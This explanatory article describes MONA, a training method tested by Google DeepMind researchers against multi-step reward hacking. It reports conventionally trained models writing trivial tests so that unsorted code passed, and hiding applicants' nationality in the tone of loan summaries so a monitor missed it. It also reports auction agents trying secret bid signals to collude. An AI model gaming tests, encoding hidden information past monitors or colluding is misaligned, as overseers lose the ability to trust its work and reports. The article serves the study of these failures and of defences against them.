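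The team at Google DeepMind tested this on Camera Dropbox and on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they trained with a learned critic. In the language tasks, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward could influence the first step.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were valid, but nobody checked that they covered the problem. Suppose valid tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial, and the code earns the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with both rewards, so trivial tests earn 1.1 and thorough tests earn 0.7. MONA credits that step with only the 0.1 in both cases, so it does not favor trivial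 tests.

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to cheat. After about 500 training steps, it wrote ten tests for a sorting problem that all used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. This earned slightly more reward than actually sorting because there was a small penalty for long programs. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It received less measured reward but did much better on separate high-quality tests, and the difference held over ten runs of each method.

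In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. With ordinary training, the model's average exceeded 0.4, even though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants, for whom rejection was always correct, than for Welsh ones.

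When the researchers swapped only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed near 0.4. The monitor didn't teach the model to hide the information. Even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed it through tone.

They also built an auction in which two agents could profit by taking turns winning at very low prices. Some agents tried secret signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show that they valued the item highly. But the agents settled on bidding up to their limits under both methods, so the test did not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

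*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original team's published results and adds new runs in which the overseer is a trained model.

| Training method | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Most of the failures in the last row were agents that never managed to do the task. Heath trained them for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might help. But the learned overseer also subtracted an estimate of how likely the agent was to hack. Training the overseer required examples already labelled as hacks, and MONA's main attraction is that it should work without them.

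### What MONA gives up

MONA can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but a very capable agent may be able to do a lot of harm in a small step.

The approval must also not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results. They gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to the copy's decision. The hack came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Cutting the link between the agent's own steps wasn't enough when the reward could still return through the copy's decision.

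The MONA paper proves that if the approval of each step equals the exact future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. It offers this as proof that MONA needn't limit performance. But if the original reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and a perfect critic of that reward would approve of blocking the camera. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that was best for the intended reward, which counts a second box as a loss. MONA's safety therefore comes from replacing the critic's forecast with a judgement that doesn't share the reward's faults.

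However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary training could find the move because winning at Go is a reward without loopholes, but an overseer asked to approve it beforehand would probably have refused. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking. They suggest it for later systems that people can no longer supervise that way, and for special cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.
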